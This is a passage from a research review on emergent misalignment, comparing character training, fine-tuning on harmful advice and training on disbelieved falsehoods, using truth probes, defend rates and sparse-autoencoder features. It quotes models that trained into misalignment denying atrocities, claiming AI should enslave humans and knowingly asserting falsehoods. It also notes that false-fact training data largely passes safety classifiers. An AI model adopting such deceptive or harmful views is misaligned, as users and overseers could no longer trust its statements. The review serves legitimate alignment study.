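| Harmful advice | Llama 3.3 70B | 0.28 (historical evil only) | 56% | 82% |
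| Harmful advice | Qwen 3 8B | 0.15 (historical evil only) | 48% or more | 79% or more |

Sturgeon and colleagues conclude that SFT mostly changes what a model says, training on harmful advice changes what it takes to be true, and OCT falls in between. The differences in behaviour are large and appear in both model families. The original assistants almost never defended a false claim, and the models trained with SFT were only somewhat more committed to their characters' claims.

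Sturgeon and colleagues give an example of low commitment in which the SFT model, speaking as Darwin, has asserted that the aether carries light. When the user objects, it replies that it is no physicist and "ought not to have spoken with such certainty". The team interprets this as the model keeping the role but giving up the belief. However, the prompt describes Darwin as modest and inclined to hedge on speculation, so a model that fully shared his outlook might well give the same reply. Part of the difference between SFT and the other methods could come from how stubborn each method makes a character. Testing more dogmatic characters would help settle this.

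The model trained on harmful advice replied very differently. After claiming that Pol Pot's evacuation of Cambodia's cities harmed nobody, it acknowledged that the matter might look otherwise, then repeated the claim almost word for word. A judge counts this as defending the claim. But the models that Slocum and colleagues trained on synthetic documents often argued back with supporting details, which is better evidence that a claim has become part of a model's wider picture of the world.

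### Why a gap of 0.93 is not a lift of 0.93

Sturgeon and colleagues' main evidence that a model takes on a character's beliefs selectively is what they call the protection gap:

protection gap = (change in era-believed score) − (change in era-false score).

On Llama at layer 56, the gap was 0.93 after SFT, 0.86 with the system prompt alone, 0.56 after OCT and 0.46 with 32 biographical examples. These gaps are in raw probe points, not fractions of the distance between the average falsehood and the average truth, so 0.93 does not mean that a belief moved almost all the way from false to true. A gap can also be large without the character's beliefs rising at all. At layer 30, SFT lowered the era-false statements by 1.67 points and the era-believed ones by only 0.07, which gives a gap of 1.60. The team therefore describes the character's beliefs as protected from most of a general drop.

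After SFT, the era-believed statements averaged 0.43 on Llama on the 0-to-1 scale, a lift of 0.05, so they must have started at about 0.38. Outdated science apparently scored as fairly plausible even before SFT, perhaps because pretraining includes many old texts that assert it. Era-true statements averaged 0.86, so SFT left the characters' false beliefs below the midpoint and far below their true ones.

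The figure of 0.12 for OCT on Llama is a protection gap on the 0-to-1 scale, measured at layer 30, so it should be compared cautiously with the lifts for SFT and harmful training that Sturgeon and colleagues set beside it. The lift for harmful training comes from layer 56, where OCT's gap is 0.20. Neither OCT figure shows how far the era-believed statements rose, because a fall in the era-false ones would produce the same gap.

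It is also uncertain whether OCT changes a model's representations more than SFT does. On Qwen, the gap is larger for OCT with native probes (0.089, against 0.047 for SFT) but larger for SFT with frozen probes (0.089, against 0.050 for OCT). On Llama, the raw gap after OCT is smaller than the gap from the system prompt alone, even though the OCT models had a system prompt too. Recalibrating the frozen probe raises OCT's gap on Llama, but OCT's lead over SFT is still much clearer in behaviour than in the probe readings.

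In Llama, most of the gap came from reading about historical people in general, and reading about the right person added a modest amount. At layer 30, the gap was 0.88 with 32 examples from the right biography, 0.67 with examples from the other characters' lives, and about 0.35 with encyclopedia-style facts. In Qwen, only the right biography produced a positive gap.

### Testing the comparison with harmful training

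The main lift figure for harmful training, 0.28, covers only claims about historical evil, while the 56% defend rate covers all 13 categories. On Llama, the lift ranges by category from 0.29 for the denial of atrocities to 0.01 for ordinary factual errors, and averages 0.11. On Qwen 3 8B, it averages only 0.04, the same as the lift from training a character by SFT.

One argument for the narrower set is that historical evil may be the best available counterpart to a character's own beliefs. Nothing about bad medical advice suggests that Paris is the capital of Germany, just as nothing about Darwin suggests that the Sun orbits the Earth. Denial of atrocities had the largest lift in all three models, followed by praise for perpetrators, so this pattern was not a fluke of one training run. But using the narrower set compares averages over whole sets of a character's beliefs with the two categories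 that moved most. Many of the statements in these categories are also partly moral judgements, such as that Hitler was a visionary leader, whereas the characters' beliefs are mostly about science and history. Conspiracy theories, such as a staged moon landing, may be a closer match to outdated science. Their lift was 0.16 on Llama and 0.02 on Qwen 3 8B.

Sturgeon and colleagues report that even the historical-evil claims moved towards true but did not cross the threshold. So a lift of 0.28 does not mean that Llama came to represent the Holocaust as a fabrication. Training on synthetic documents goes further on this test than either kind of training here, since Slocum and colleagues' standard probe usually classified their less outlandish implanted facts as true.

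The behavioural results for harmful training are harder to interpret, because the EM models defended mundane errors as well as claims about atrocities. Across the 13 categories, the defend rate had only a weak and statistically uncertain relationship with the lift, and the rate of consistent reasoning had none. To test whether the models would now defend any statement, the team also challenged them on true ones. Llama defended 55% of its false statements but only 35% of its true ones, and Qwen 3 8B defended 43% and 21%. The original models defended true statements more often than false ones.

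Sturgeon and colleagues infer that the EM models are committed to their false claims in particular. But the models may instead have learned from thousands of pieces of bad advice to give bad answers, which would also lead them to defend falsehoods and abandon truths. The test may also cause the behaviour it is meant to measure. Bigelow and colleagues argue that text in the context serves as evidence about who is speaking. If so, a false claim presented as the model's own words could be enough to make it respond as an unreliable speaker, which harmful training has made more likely. That would help explain how Llama could give misaligned answers to only 6% of open questions and still defend more than half of its planted falsehoods. Sturgeon and colleagues instead suggest that safety training still suppresses harmful answers while the underlying change remains.

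Models trained on a character were much more selective about which statements they defended. Sturgeon and colleagues report that these models defended statements believed in the character's era more often as the strength of the method increased, but under all four methods they rarely defended matched statements that were considered false in that era. A model that defends the existence of the aether but gives up the claim that the Sun circles the Earth is behaving as someone with a particular outlook would. In this respect, OCT looks more like the adoption of a worldview than training on harmful advice does.

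### Does the amount of training explain the difference?

The models trained on harmful advice (EM models) had seen about 7,000 examples, while the SFT characters had seen 300. To rule out this difference as an explanation, the team trained models on Ada Lovelace's answers with the same settings and number of examples as the harmful training.

| Examples | Model | Lift, Lovelace | Lift, harmful advice | Defended, Lovelace | Defended, harmful advice |
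|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | Qwen 3 8B | 0.07 | 0.03 | 10% | 41% |
| 4,000 | Llama 3.3 70B | −0.03 | 0.18 | 2% | 49% |
| 7,049 | Qwen 3 8B | −0.05 | 0.29 | 10% | 33% |
| 7,049 | Llama 3.3 70B | 0.17 | 0.44 | 3% | 46% |

Harmful training produced the larger lift in three of the four comparisons, and in the fourth both lifts were close to zero. The control makes it unlikely that the amount of training explains the whole difference, although it covers only one character. It also makes the probe figures look less certain, because harmful training on about 7,000 examples gave a lift of 0.44 on Llama in the control but 0.28 in the main experiment. On Qwen, the lifts were 0.29 and 0.15. These gaps are as large as some of the differences between methods.

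The table also shows that the probe reading and the defend rate don't always rise together. After harmful training with 4,000 examples, Qwen's probe reading was almost unchanged, but the model still defended 41% of its false claims. With 7,049 examples, the Lovelace model on Llama had a lift of 0.17 and defended almost nothing. OCT's high defend rate may therefore be due in good part to its preference training, which penalizes answering like the ordinary assistant.

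Within the SFT characters, a claim's probe score correlates weakly with whether the model defends the claim (r = 0.21). The correlation remains when the team uses the rise in the score instead of the score itself, so it doesn't merely reflect which claims sounded plausible from the start. But it accounts for only about 4% of the variation, much too little for either measure to replace the other.

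Another control trained Qwen 2.5 14B on insecure code, which contains no false statements about the world, instead of harmful medical advice. Only 1.3% of the model's answers were then misaligned, compared with 12.6% after medical advice. The probe's score for claims denying atrocities still rose by 0.23, compared with 0.41 after medical advice. The shift in what the probe classifies as true therefore doesn't depend on training with explicit falsehoods. But the score fell by 0.36 for claims in favour of AI taking control from humans, and by 0.31 for those in favour of betraying friends and partners. If the model had taken on a generally villainous outlook, these scores should have risen too.

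### A selected role or a changed worldview

To explain their results, Sturgeon and colleagues suggest that a model already contains Darwin as one of many roles, and that prompting or light training selects this role without changing the model's modern knowledge. In their account, training on harmful advice has no existing role to limit its effects, so it changes associations between harm, authority and truth throughout the model. They offer this as a hypothesis because they haven't identified the mechanism.

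A model with Darwin's outlook should give lower scores to truths he would reject, such as continental drift, as well as higher scores to falsehoods he would believe, such as the aether. Prompting, ICL and SFT did not detectably lower the scores of such truths, which fits the idea that the model keeps its modern knowledge. This comparison is less secure than the main one because the two sets of true statements do not match closely in topic. OCT did lower the scores of these truths, clearly on Llama and slightly on Qwen, where the relative drop was 0.036 with a native probe. So training a character can change how a model scores both kinds of statement if the training goes deep enough. This fits a difference of degree between roles and worldviews better than a sharp division.

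The team's other evidence is that training on harmful advice rotated the truth direction much further than SFT did. On Llama, the cosine was 0.58 after harmful training and 0.97 after SFT. Harmful training gave a cosine of 0.49 on Qwen 3 8B and 0.35 on Qwen 2.5 14B. But the SFT characters had trained on far fewer examples, and OCT also rotated the truth direction, so rotation may largely reflect how much a model has changed, whatever it has learned. Rotation also doesn't correspond very well to the size of the shift in belief, since the truth direction rotated more in Qwen 3 8B than in Llama but the lift was smaller.

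The system prompt might explain the difference, and the study cannot rule this out. The SFT characters were trained and tested with a prompt that assigned them the role of Darwin, whereas the medical advice came from an assistant with no assigned role. The character prompt might work like Slocum and colleagues' instruction to pretend, which kept false facts from becoming beliefs outside the pretence. Training on bad medical advice with a prompt that assigns the role of a quack, and on Darwin's answers with no prompt, would show how much of the difference comes from the training material and how much from the prompt.

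Other researchers think that harmful training also selects a role. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) cites earlier evidence that features representing a "misaligned persona" in a model's activations cause emergent misalignment. It adds that this account doesn't predict how coherent the persona will be, or whether the persona explains everything the model does. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) considers whether harmful training instead damages the model's ability to keep characters apart. It proposes testing this by training a model on harmful data while an added objective keeps its answers as other characters unchanged. If the assistant still turned harmful, a shift towards bad characters would be enough to explain the effect. Damage to the model's ability to keep characters apart would fit the EM models' readiness to defend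 almost any falsehood and their mixed readings on betrayal and AI control.

Role-play can imitate belief on most tests, which is a difficulty for all these accounts. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?* argues that current measures can't distinguish a model that believes a claim from one that is playing someone who does. As a partial remedy, it suggests using harmful beliefs, since a model might refuse to play those. *To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?* gives this some support. It found that the beliefs training attached to the Qwen3 persona affected behaviour less if acting on them would harm the user. By that standard, a model that defends Pol Pot offers stronger evidence of belief than one that defends the aether. But harmful training probably weakens the refusals on which the remedy depends.

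### Why three studies disagree about prompting

Sturgeon and colleagues describe prompting as a shallow change that hardly affects what the model represents as true. But Slocum and colleagues' standard probe usually classified a prompted falsehood as true, and in Lampinen and colleagues' experiments, a conversation was enough to reverse the truth readings for its topic. The studies differ in several ways.

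| | Slocum and colleagues | Lampinen and colleagues | Sturgeon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text before the claim | A prompt that argues for the false fact | A conversation in which the model affirms related claims | A prompt that describes a person and a period |
| Claims | Invented facts, from recent events to the law of gravity | Chakras and the model's own consciousness | Outdated beliefs of 15 characters |
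| Where the probe reads | The end of an answer in the model's turn | The word "Yes" or "No" in the model's turn | The end of a statement in the user's turn |
| Result | Reversed, except for most egregious facts | Reversed for the topic, stable for general facts | Outdated beliefs remain on the false side |

The position of the probe is the easiest of these to check, and it made little difference when Sturgeon and colleagues rescored their statements in the model's turn. Von Klinski and colleagues also read answers in the model's turn, on the same Llama model, and the probe they trained on chat statements still usually scored the true answer above the character's false one after a character's prompt. The choice of layer doesn't seem to be the explanation either, at least for the conversations. Lampinen and colleagues found the reversal in Gemma from about a third of the way through the model,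 where truth first becomes readable, and through the later layers.

The choice of claims probably matters more. Slocum and colleagues' prompts were least effective with egregious falsehoods, which contradict things the model knows well. Phlogiston, miasma and the aether are textbook examples of discarded theories, so claims that they are real are closer to egregious falsehoods than a claim about which league a golfer decided to join. The two studies may not disagree much on claims of similar difficulty. The choice of claims can't be the whole explanation, though, because Gemma normally answered most questions about chakras correctly and got all of them wrong after the conversation.

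The most important difference seems to be what the prompt contains. Slocum and colleagues selected the most persuasive prompt they could find for each fact. The chakras conversation also states its claims outright, over several turns. Darwin's prompt doesn't mention the aether, so the model has to work out that a naturalist in 1882 would have believed in it, and nothing in the prompt offers a reason to think he was right. Similarly, the conversation never touched on Lampinen and colleagues' general science questions, and the readings for those questions stayed stable too.

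The prompts also differ in whose belief they present. A persuasive prompt describes how the world is, and in the chakras conversation the assistant speaks for itself. A character prompt attributes a point of view to somebody else, and the model can represent what Darwin thought without representing it as true. Lampinen and colleagues' much weaker results with openly fictional stories support this explanation. Their debate between two copies of a model complicates it, because the readings reversed with each change of speaker even though the debate was plainly scripted. But each speaker stated its case at length, so explicit assertion may matter more than sincerity.

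Part of the disagreement comes from how the teams summarize their scores. The other two teams score a false answer together with the true one, whereas Sturgeon and colleagues emphasize that outdated beliefs stay on the false side. At layer 30, the character prompt lowered the scores of simple truths by about 1.5 points more than those of falsehoods believed in the character's era, which a measure of relative position would count as a considerable change. This difference may be an artefact, because the probe is unreliable at that layer in the chat format. But at layer 56, where the probe did work, the protection gap was almost as large with the prompt alone as after SFT.

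A direct test would place a single claim, such as the aether's role in carrying light, after three kinds of text: the prompt assigning the role of Darwin, a prompt that argues for the aether, and a conversation in which the assistant comes to accept it. With the same probe and scoring rule throughout, any remaining difference would have to come from the text. If the probe's reading reversed after the argument but not after the role prompt, that would show that prompting can change what a model encodes as true, at least while the prompt is present. Even that change would fall well short of the commitment that training on documents produces, since Slocum and colleagues' prompted models readily gave up their claims in debate.

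## Training a model to state what it disbelieves

Supervised fine-tuning can leave a model asserting claims that its activations still represent as false. The model keeps its knowledge of the world, but Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) found evidence in *Knowingly Wrong* that the mismatch can itself do damage. They trained models on false answers with no harmful content, and the models that disbelieved those answers most strongly gave the most misaligned answers to unrelated questions.

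This could matter for routine updates. Developers retrain deployed models when laws or governments change, and a true update can contradict what a model learned in pretraining as sharply as a falsehood does. A model that learns to repeat an update without accepting it might develop the same problem, though the team used only false claims when training models to contradict what they knew.

### Five grades of wrong answers

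The first experiment used wrong answers in four fields: arithmetic word problems, cooking, the rules of sports, and trivia questions from Dubiński, Betley and colleagues' *Conditional misalignment* (2026). A model wrote an answer containing one plausible mistake, then rewrote it three times, making it more wrong each time. GPT-4.1-mini rated the wrongness of every version from 1 to 10. The team sorted the answers into five grades and fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on each grade separately. The training data included the questions and answers but not the instructions that had produced the mistakes.

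One arithmetic problem is to find 90% of half of 240, which is 108. The grade 1 solution has the right calculation but gives 110 as the answer. The grade 3 solution has one misread quantity and gives 324, and the grade 5 solution has several errors and gives 240. The grades are less convincing for trivia. For a question about where to see the Eiffel Tower, the grade 1 answer is Madrid, the grade 3 answer is London, and the grade 5 answer is that it floats in the Gulf of Mexico. London is no more wrong than Madrid, and the grade 5 answer is absurd as well as false.

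To measure belief, the team gave the model multiple-choice questions with six options: the true answer and one wrong answer from each grade. They averaged the probability of each option over several orderings so that a preference for a particular letter would not affect the result. To measure misalignment, they used open-ended questions from the study by Jan Betley and colleagues that first described emergent misalignment, and tests from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI).

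After training on the mildest arithmetic errors, 4% of the model's answers were misaligned, compared with more than 60% after training on the worst. In all four fields, misalignment was greater when the original model had given a lower probability to answers like those in the training data. The correlations were above 0.8 on the Betley questions and above 0.7 on the AISI tests. With five grades per field, a correlation of 0.8 would arise by chance about one time in ten, so the agreement between fields is better evidence than any single correlation. Scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed, so the training is unlikely to have simply damaged the model.

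### Three measures that disagree

After this training, the model's written answers to new questions were about as wrong as the ones it had trained on, but it still preferred the true answer in multiple-choice questions. The more wrong the training answers were, the less clearly the truth probe separated answers of that kind from true ones. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues call the disagreement among these results internal inconsistency. Both this inconsistency and misalignment were greater when the training answers were more wrong.

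Only the multiple-choice result clearly supports the claim that the model still knows the true answer. That evidence is limited because the training data contained written answers but no multiple-choice questions, so the model may have learned a habit that doesn't extend to choosing a letter. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* describes a similar problem in models trained to lie. Standard supervised fine-tuning shapes a model's actions more than its beliefs, so a trained falsehood may be a reflex instead of a deliberate deception. To show that a model is knowingly wrong, researchers would need evidence that it uses the true answer while writing the false one.

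### One false fact, taught in two ways

The second experiment changed one fact at a time. From 20 candidates, the team kept the 12 for which a truth probe on the original model clearly favoured the true version. Many were news events, but others concerned Pluto, mitochondria and the largest ocean. For each fact, the model answered 120 questions under different prompts, and the team then removed the prompts and used the answers as training data. The 2016 Brexit referendum shows how the versions differ.

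| Dataset | What the prompt contained when the model wrote the answers | What the answers take for granted |
|---|---|---|
| True | An account of the vote to leave and of Britain's departure, with the assurance that the model has no doubt about them | Britain is outside the EU |
| Instructed-false | A description of a model that answers questions about Britain and the EU incorrectly, always on the basis that Remain won 52% to 48%, and never admits that this is false | Britain is still in the EU |
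| Immersive-false | A description of a world in which Remain won, the consequences that followed, and the assurance that the model knows this to be true | Britain is still in the EU |

One of the questions is whether a phone plan with EU roaming applies on a trip from London to Paris. An answer in the true dataset must account for Britain having left the EU, while an answer in either false dataset can treat the traveller as living in a member state. Other questions are requests for a pub quiz, a school newsletter or a plan for a weekend in Paris. Claude screened the false answers and rejected any that stated the real result or hinted that something was wrong.

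All the trained models asserted their false claims. To find out how much of the original belief remained, the team ran true and false statements about each fact through the trained model and calculated

surviving belief = (mean score of true statements − mean score of false statements) / standard deviation of scores on unrelated prompts.

The scores come from a truth probe. In an invented example, the true statements about the referendum average 2.0 before training, the false ones average −1.0, and the standard deviation is 1.5. The same calculation gives a prior belief of 2.0. If the averages after training are 1.0 for the true statements and 0.4 for the false ones, the surviving belief is 0.4, so the true statements still score slightly higher. If the averages are 0.2 and 0.8, the surviving belief is −0.4, and the false statements now score higher.

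Among the models trained on instructed-false data, those that kept more of their belief in the truth were more misaligned. The correlation across facts was 0.96 on the Betley questions and 0.77 on the AISI tests. The 0.96 excludes Pluto, whose model was more misaligned than its remaining belief would predict. The 0.77 is quite uncertain because there were so few facts, and a 95% confidence interval around it runs from roughly 0.3 to 0.9.

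The immersive version caused less misalignment than the instructed version for all 12 facts on the Betley questions and for 11 on the AISI tests, where the two versions tied for mitochondria. Most immersive models had a surviving belief below zero, meaning that the probe now scored the false claim above the true one. But at the same level of surviving belief, immersive models were still less misaligned than instructed ones, so something else about the two datasets must matter too.

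The difference between the versions was greatest for the claims about Pluto, mitochondria and the largest ocean, and almost disappeared for some news events, such as Jon Fosse's Nobel Prize. The first three claims concern textbook facts, similar to those Slocum and colleagues found hardest to overturn with synthetic documents. How the data presents a claim may therefore matter most when the claim contradicts something the model has learned well.

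Misalignment also appeared mainly on certain tests. For the two facts the team checked, general knowledge scores stayed within about a point of the original model's, but scores for following detailed instructions were five to eight points lower after instructed-false training than after true training. The model complied with harmful requests slightly more often after training on the false referendum result than after training on the true one, but less often after training on a false claim about Germany's cannabis law.

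### Harmless-looking data

Screening these datasets for harmful content would flag almost nothing. The safety classifier Llama Guard flagged at most 2.25% of any false-fact dataset, and GPT-4o flagged at most 1.25%. Both flagged 76% to 99% of the data in datasets of bad medical or financial advice. Llama Guard also flagged almost half of a dataset of prudent financial advice, while GPT-4o flagged none of it, so Llama Guard responds partly to the topic.

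A simple classifier that only counted words could distinguish the answers of the two false versions with 89% accuracy. When the team trained it on six facts and tested it on a seventh, its accuracy fell to about 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. It had evidently learned wording tied to particular facts and little that would help screen new data.

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues also tried persona vectors, which are directions in a model's activations that correspond to traits such as dishonesty. Both false versions scored higher than true data on hallucination, dishonesty and manipulativeness, but their scores were similar to each other. Any difference on the "evil" vector was in the wrong direction, with immersive data scoring higher on three of the seven facts tested. The sycophancy vector did separate the two versions, with instructed-false data scoring higher on all seven facts. The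 team doubts that this would help with other data, because the prompt used to generate the instructed-false answers demanded compliance, and the vector may have detected only that.

### Whether disbelief causes the misalignment

The comparison between the two false versions is the best evidence for a causal effect, because the claim and the questions stay the same. But the prompts gave the model different roles. In the instructed-false version, it wrote as a system that secretly misleads people, while in the immersive version it wrote as one that believes what it asserts. Its answers may carry traces of those roles. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) raises this possibility for earlier experiments of this kind, in which fine-tuning might "distill" misalignment from the prompt into the trained model. The paper also reports emergent misalignment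 from reinforcement learning, which provides only a score for each answer, so emergent misalignment doesn't always depend on such traces. But in the referendum experiment, traces of a deceptive role could explain both the higher misalignment and the higher surviving belief, without one causing the other.

In the first experiment, text that was more wrong was also less plausible and often stranger. An experiment by Dubiński and colleagues makes it unlikely that strangeness alone explains the result. They collected obviously wrong trivia answers from five models, ranked them by how improbable each was for the model they planned to train, and built a dataset from each rank. Under a test prompt that presented wrong trivia answers as a game, DeepSeek-V3.1 gave misaligned answers 18% to 25% of the time after training on any of these datasets. The rate fell slightly as the text became less probable.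 The model presumably disbelieved all the answers about equally, since they were all obviously wrong.

Other studies have produced mixed results on whether more blatant errors do more harm. Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on incorrect answers in eight fields, including maths and science. Subtle errors led to slightly more misalignment than obvious ones, the opposite of what the disbelief account predicts. Their scoring may have contributed to this result, because it treated absurd or satirical answers as incoherent, and models trained on obvious errors gave more of those.

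*LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared versions of Llama 3.1 8B trained on correct, subtly wrong and severely wrong data. It measured deception by how often the model's final answer contradicted its beliefs.

| Training data | Correct | Subtly wrong | Severely wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 22% | 29% | 34% |
| Mathematics | 24% | 24% | 31% |
| Computer code | 25% | 32% | 27% |

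The disbelief account fits medicine and mathematics better than code, because insecure code is not a false statement that a model could disbelieve. The effects are also modest, since the original model already had a deception rate of 27%.

Disbelief doesn't seem to be necessary for emergent misalignment. In *Aesthetic Preferences Can Cause Emergent Misalignment*, Woodruff (2025) produced it by training models to express unpopular tastes, which are neither true nor false, and traced the effect to their unpopularity. Similarly, *Will Any Crap Cause Emergent Misalignment?* reports that training on harmless but scatological answers caused more misalignment than a non-scatological control. Disbelieved answers may be one example of a broader class of answers that an ordinary assistant would not give. That wouldn't explain why the effect spreads, but *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment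 Is Hard* finds that a general change is more stable and efficient than a narrow one.

Disbelief also does not seem to be sufficient to cause misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues trained a model on incorrect answers to trivia questions, which it had good reason to disbelieve. When the training data included the instruction to answer incorrectly, misalignment largely disappeared from tests without that instruction.

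A stronger test would vary the belief and keep the training text the same. Researchers could use SDF to convince one copy of a model that Remain won, give another copy equivalent documents about the real result, and then train both on the same instructed-false answers. Disbelief would be the likely cause if only the second copy became misaligned, but something in the answers would be more likely if both did. The candidate facts that the team dropped offer an easier test. They concerned events after the model's training cutoff, so the model had no true belief for false answers to contradict. If disbelief is the cause, training on those answers should do little harm.

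### What misaligned models believe

Sturgeon and colleagues found that harmful training moved a probe's scores for false claims towards "true". In Villegas-Suarez and colleagues' second experiment, however, the models that still ranked the truth well above the falsehood they had learned were the most misaligned. The first result suggests that misaligned models come to believe false things, while the second suggests that they assert things they don't believe.

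The two studies tested different statements. Sturgeon and colleagues saw the largest shifts in claims about atrocities, but did not test the medical advice they had trained their models on. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues measured belief only in the claim they had trained and its true counterpart. A model trained to say that Britain is in the EU could therefore still represent Britain as outside it, but become misaligned through asserting the falsehood, and then represent the denial of an atrocity as more plausible than before. Llama's near-zero lift for ordinary factual errors fits this explanation.

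The results could be compatible even for the same statement. Suppose a true claim scores 1, its false counterpart scores 0, and training raises the false claim's score to 0.28. The false claim has moved towards "true", but the true claim still scores 0.72 higher, so a large part of the original belief remains.

The studies are harder to reconcile on how probe readings change as misalignment increases. When Sturgeon and colleagues trained Llama on three harmful datasets instead of one, misaligned answers rose from 6% to 38%, and the lift for claims about atrocities rose from 0.28 to 0.51. Part of that increase was a general shift that also raised ordinary falsehoods, but falsehoods still scored as truer in the more misaligned model. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues' second experiment found the reverse for trained claims, but the probe results from their first experiment agree with Sturgeon and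 colleagues. The answers that were most wrong produced the most misalignment, and the probe had also become worst at telling them from the truth. The type of training may therefore matter as much as the type of statement. Training on thousands of varied wrong answers could blur the distinction between true and false across a whole field, while repeating a single false claim might not.

Behavioural tests give some support to the idea that misaligned models say things they don't believe. Hu and colleagues used a benchmark that first asks a model a neutral question to establish what it believes, then pressures it to give a different answer. On one set of factual questions, the honesty score was 57 after training on correct mathematics and 34 after training on wrong mathematics. When the training data was medical advice, the scores were 55 and 38. On a second set of questions, about disinformation,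 the score was higher after training on wrong mathematics. The neutral answer is also only what the model says without pressure, so this test could miss a change in what the model represents.

Testing both kinds of statement in the same models would settle whether the results conflict. Researchers could train one model on bad medical advice, another on the instructed-false referendum answers and a third on very wrong arithmetic. They would then use the same probes and multiple-choice format to measure what each model still believed about the trained claims, untrained claims in the same field and atrocities. If the medical model still ranked true medical claims well above false ones but rated atrocity denial as more true than before, both studies' findings would hold, for different statements. If it had also come to accept the bad advice, internal inconsistency could not explain its misalignment.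 The referendum model would show whether any misaligned model starts to rate atrocity denial as more true, or only one trained on harmful material.

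## Why some narrow training spreads and some stays contained

The first known case of emergent misalignment came from insecure computer code, where disbelief is not an obvious explanation. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with an answer that contained an undisclosed security hole. Afterwards the model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers, such as that AI should enslave humans, to 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, while the original model gave none.

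That 20% comes from eight questions the team picked because they showed interesting behaviour. The rate was 6% on 48 questions registered in advance, as Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) note in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*.

Training on secure code had no such effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had explicitly asked for it, for example to teach a security class. The two insecure-code datasets contained the same answers, so the difference must come from the requests. Betley and colleagues suggest that a model generalizes from the assistant's apparent intention as well as from what the assistant writes.

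### Identical answers, different lessons

In *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, Giordani (2025) looked for this difference in the training signal. Giordani calculated the gradient of each example (its push on the weights) for one table of weights in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, using examples from both datasets, and compared the gradients' directions using cosine similarity. Gradients from the same dataset tended to point in similar directions, while those from different datasets were often at right angles or even opposed, although the answers were identical.

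The opposition may be partly an artefact, because Giordani subtracted a mean from the gradients before comparing them. Suppose two gradients are (10, 1) and (10, −1). They point in almost the same direction, with a cosine of 0.98. Subtracting their mean, (10, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which are exactly opposed. If Giordani's mean covered both datasets, the result shows that the request changes the gradient, but not that the two kinds of training pull the model in opposite directions.

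Giordani thinks that training on insecure code erodes the alignment a model acquired when it was trained as an assistant, so that older tendencies return. In one test, the pretrained model and the misaligned model gave similar probabilities to a reply wishing to kill dangerous humans, while the ordinary assistant gave it a much lower probability. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models that started with better alignment scores lost more of their alignment, though they caution that such models may simply be more sensitive to any fine-tuning.

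Erosion of assistant training can't be the whole explanation, because a pretrained model, which has no such training to lose, can also become misaligned. Betley and colleagues trained one on insecure code, and it gave misaligned answers at a high rate, whereas the same model trained on secure code did not. The exact rate is uncertain because the model answered everything in code. The team had to embed its questions in a web application, where a pop-up saying "join my cult" counts as both bad code and a bad answer. Wang and colleagues found something similar in ordinary conversation, where a version of GPT-4o without safety training became about as misaligned after fine-tuning on bad advice as the normal version did.

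### Why the general solution wins

A model could fit a dataset of bad medical advice by learning to give bad advice about medicine only, or by becoming harmful in general. Experts surveyed before the results were known failed to predict that models would become harmful in general. Soligo and colleagues showed in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* that a model can also learn the narrow solution, but only with an extra term in the loss.

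The extra term uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. If p₀(x) is the original model's probability for a next token x, and p(x) is the probability after training, then

KL = Σ p₀(x) · log[p₀(x) / p(x)],

summed over all possible tokens. The result is 0 if nothing has changed. Suppose that, on a question outside medicine, the original model gives a harmless word 90% of the time and a harmful one 10%, and training shifts this to 60% and 40%. The divergence is 0.9 · log(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 · log(0.1/0.4), or about 0.23. Adding a multiple of this number to the loss makes changes outside medicine costly, while the model remains free to learn the bad medical advice.

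Soligo and colleagues then compared the two solutions as directions inside the model. The general one reached a lower loss and was more stable, meaning that disturbing it worsened the fit less. It also had more influence on the model's predictions for text like that used in pretraining, which suggests that the model already made some use of the general direction before any harmful training.

Efficiency matters because training starts from the existing weights and moves in whichever direction lowers the loss fastest. In an invented example, one unit of change towards general harm lowers the loss by 0.5, and one unit towards bad medical advice, at right angles to it, lowers the loss by 0.3. Training will at first move five units towards general harm for every three towards bad medical advice. This can happen even if all the training data is about medicine.

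If a narrow solution fitted the data equally well and was easy to reach, a different training schedule might find it. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues tried 29 schedules, including some that repeatedly raised and lowered the learning rate, on one model and one dataset. None produced better alignment at a similar or lower training loss. The team acknowledges that the schedules may all have led to much the same solution.

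*Selective Generalization*, by Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues, compared seven ways to keep the effects of narrow training from spreading when developers have only a little alignment data. Mixing that data into the training set was not enough. Applying a KL penalty on the alignment data worked better than more sophisticated methods, though every method traded some of the new ability for alignment.

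### Features of bad characters

A general direction for harm has to come from somewhere, and Wang and colleagues looked for its origin in pretraining. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that rewrites a model's activations h as a sum of directions from a large learned dictionary:

h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is a direction, called a feature, and each f is the strength of that feature in the text the model is reading. The autoencoder learns to keep almost all the strengths at zero, so only a few features describe any one piece of text. Researchers can interpret a feature by reading the passages where it is strongest.

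The team trained an autoencoder with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's activations for pretraining text. They ranked the features by how much more strongly each one activated on 44 test questions after GPT-4o had trained on bad advice, then steered the model with each of the top 1,000. They chose ten that caused misaligned answers when added to the original model and reduced such answers when subtracted from misaligned models.

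The most powerful of the ten features activates most strongly on quotations from morally questionable characters, and the team named it the "toxic persona" feature. Several others activate on sarcasm or satire. Wang and colleagues conclude that pretraining teaches a model many characters, some of them bad, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the bad ones because they make that advice more probable. The toxic persona feature grew noticeably stronger even when only 5% of the training data was bad, though the behavioural tests still showed no misalignment at that level.

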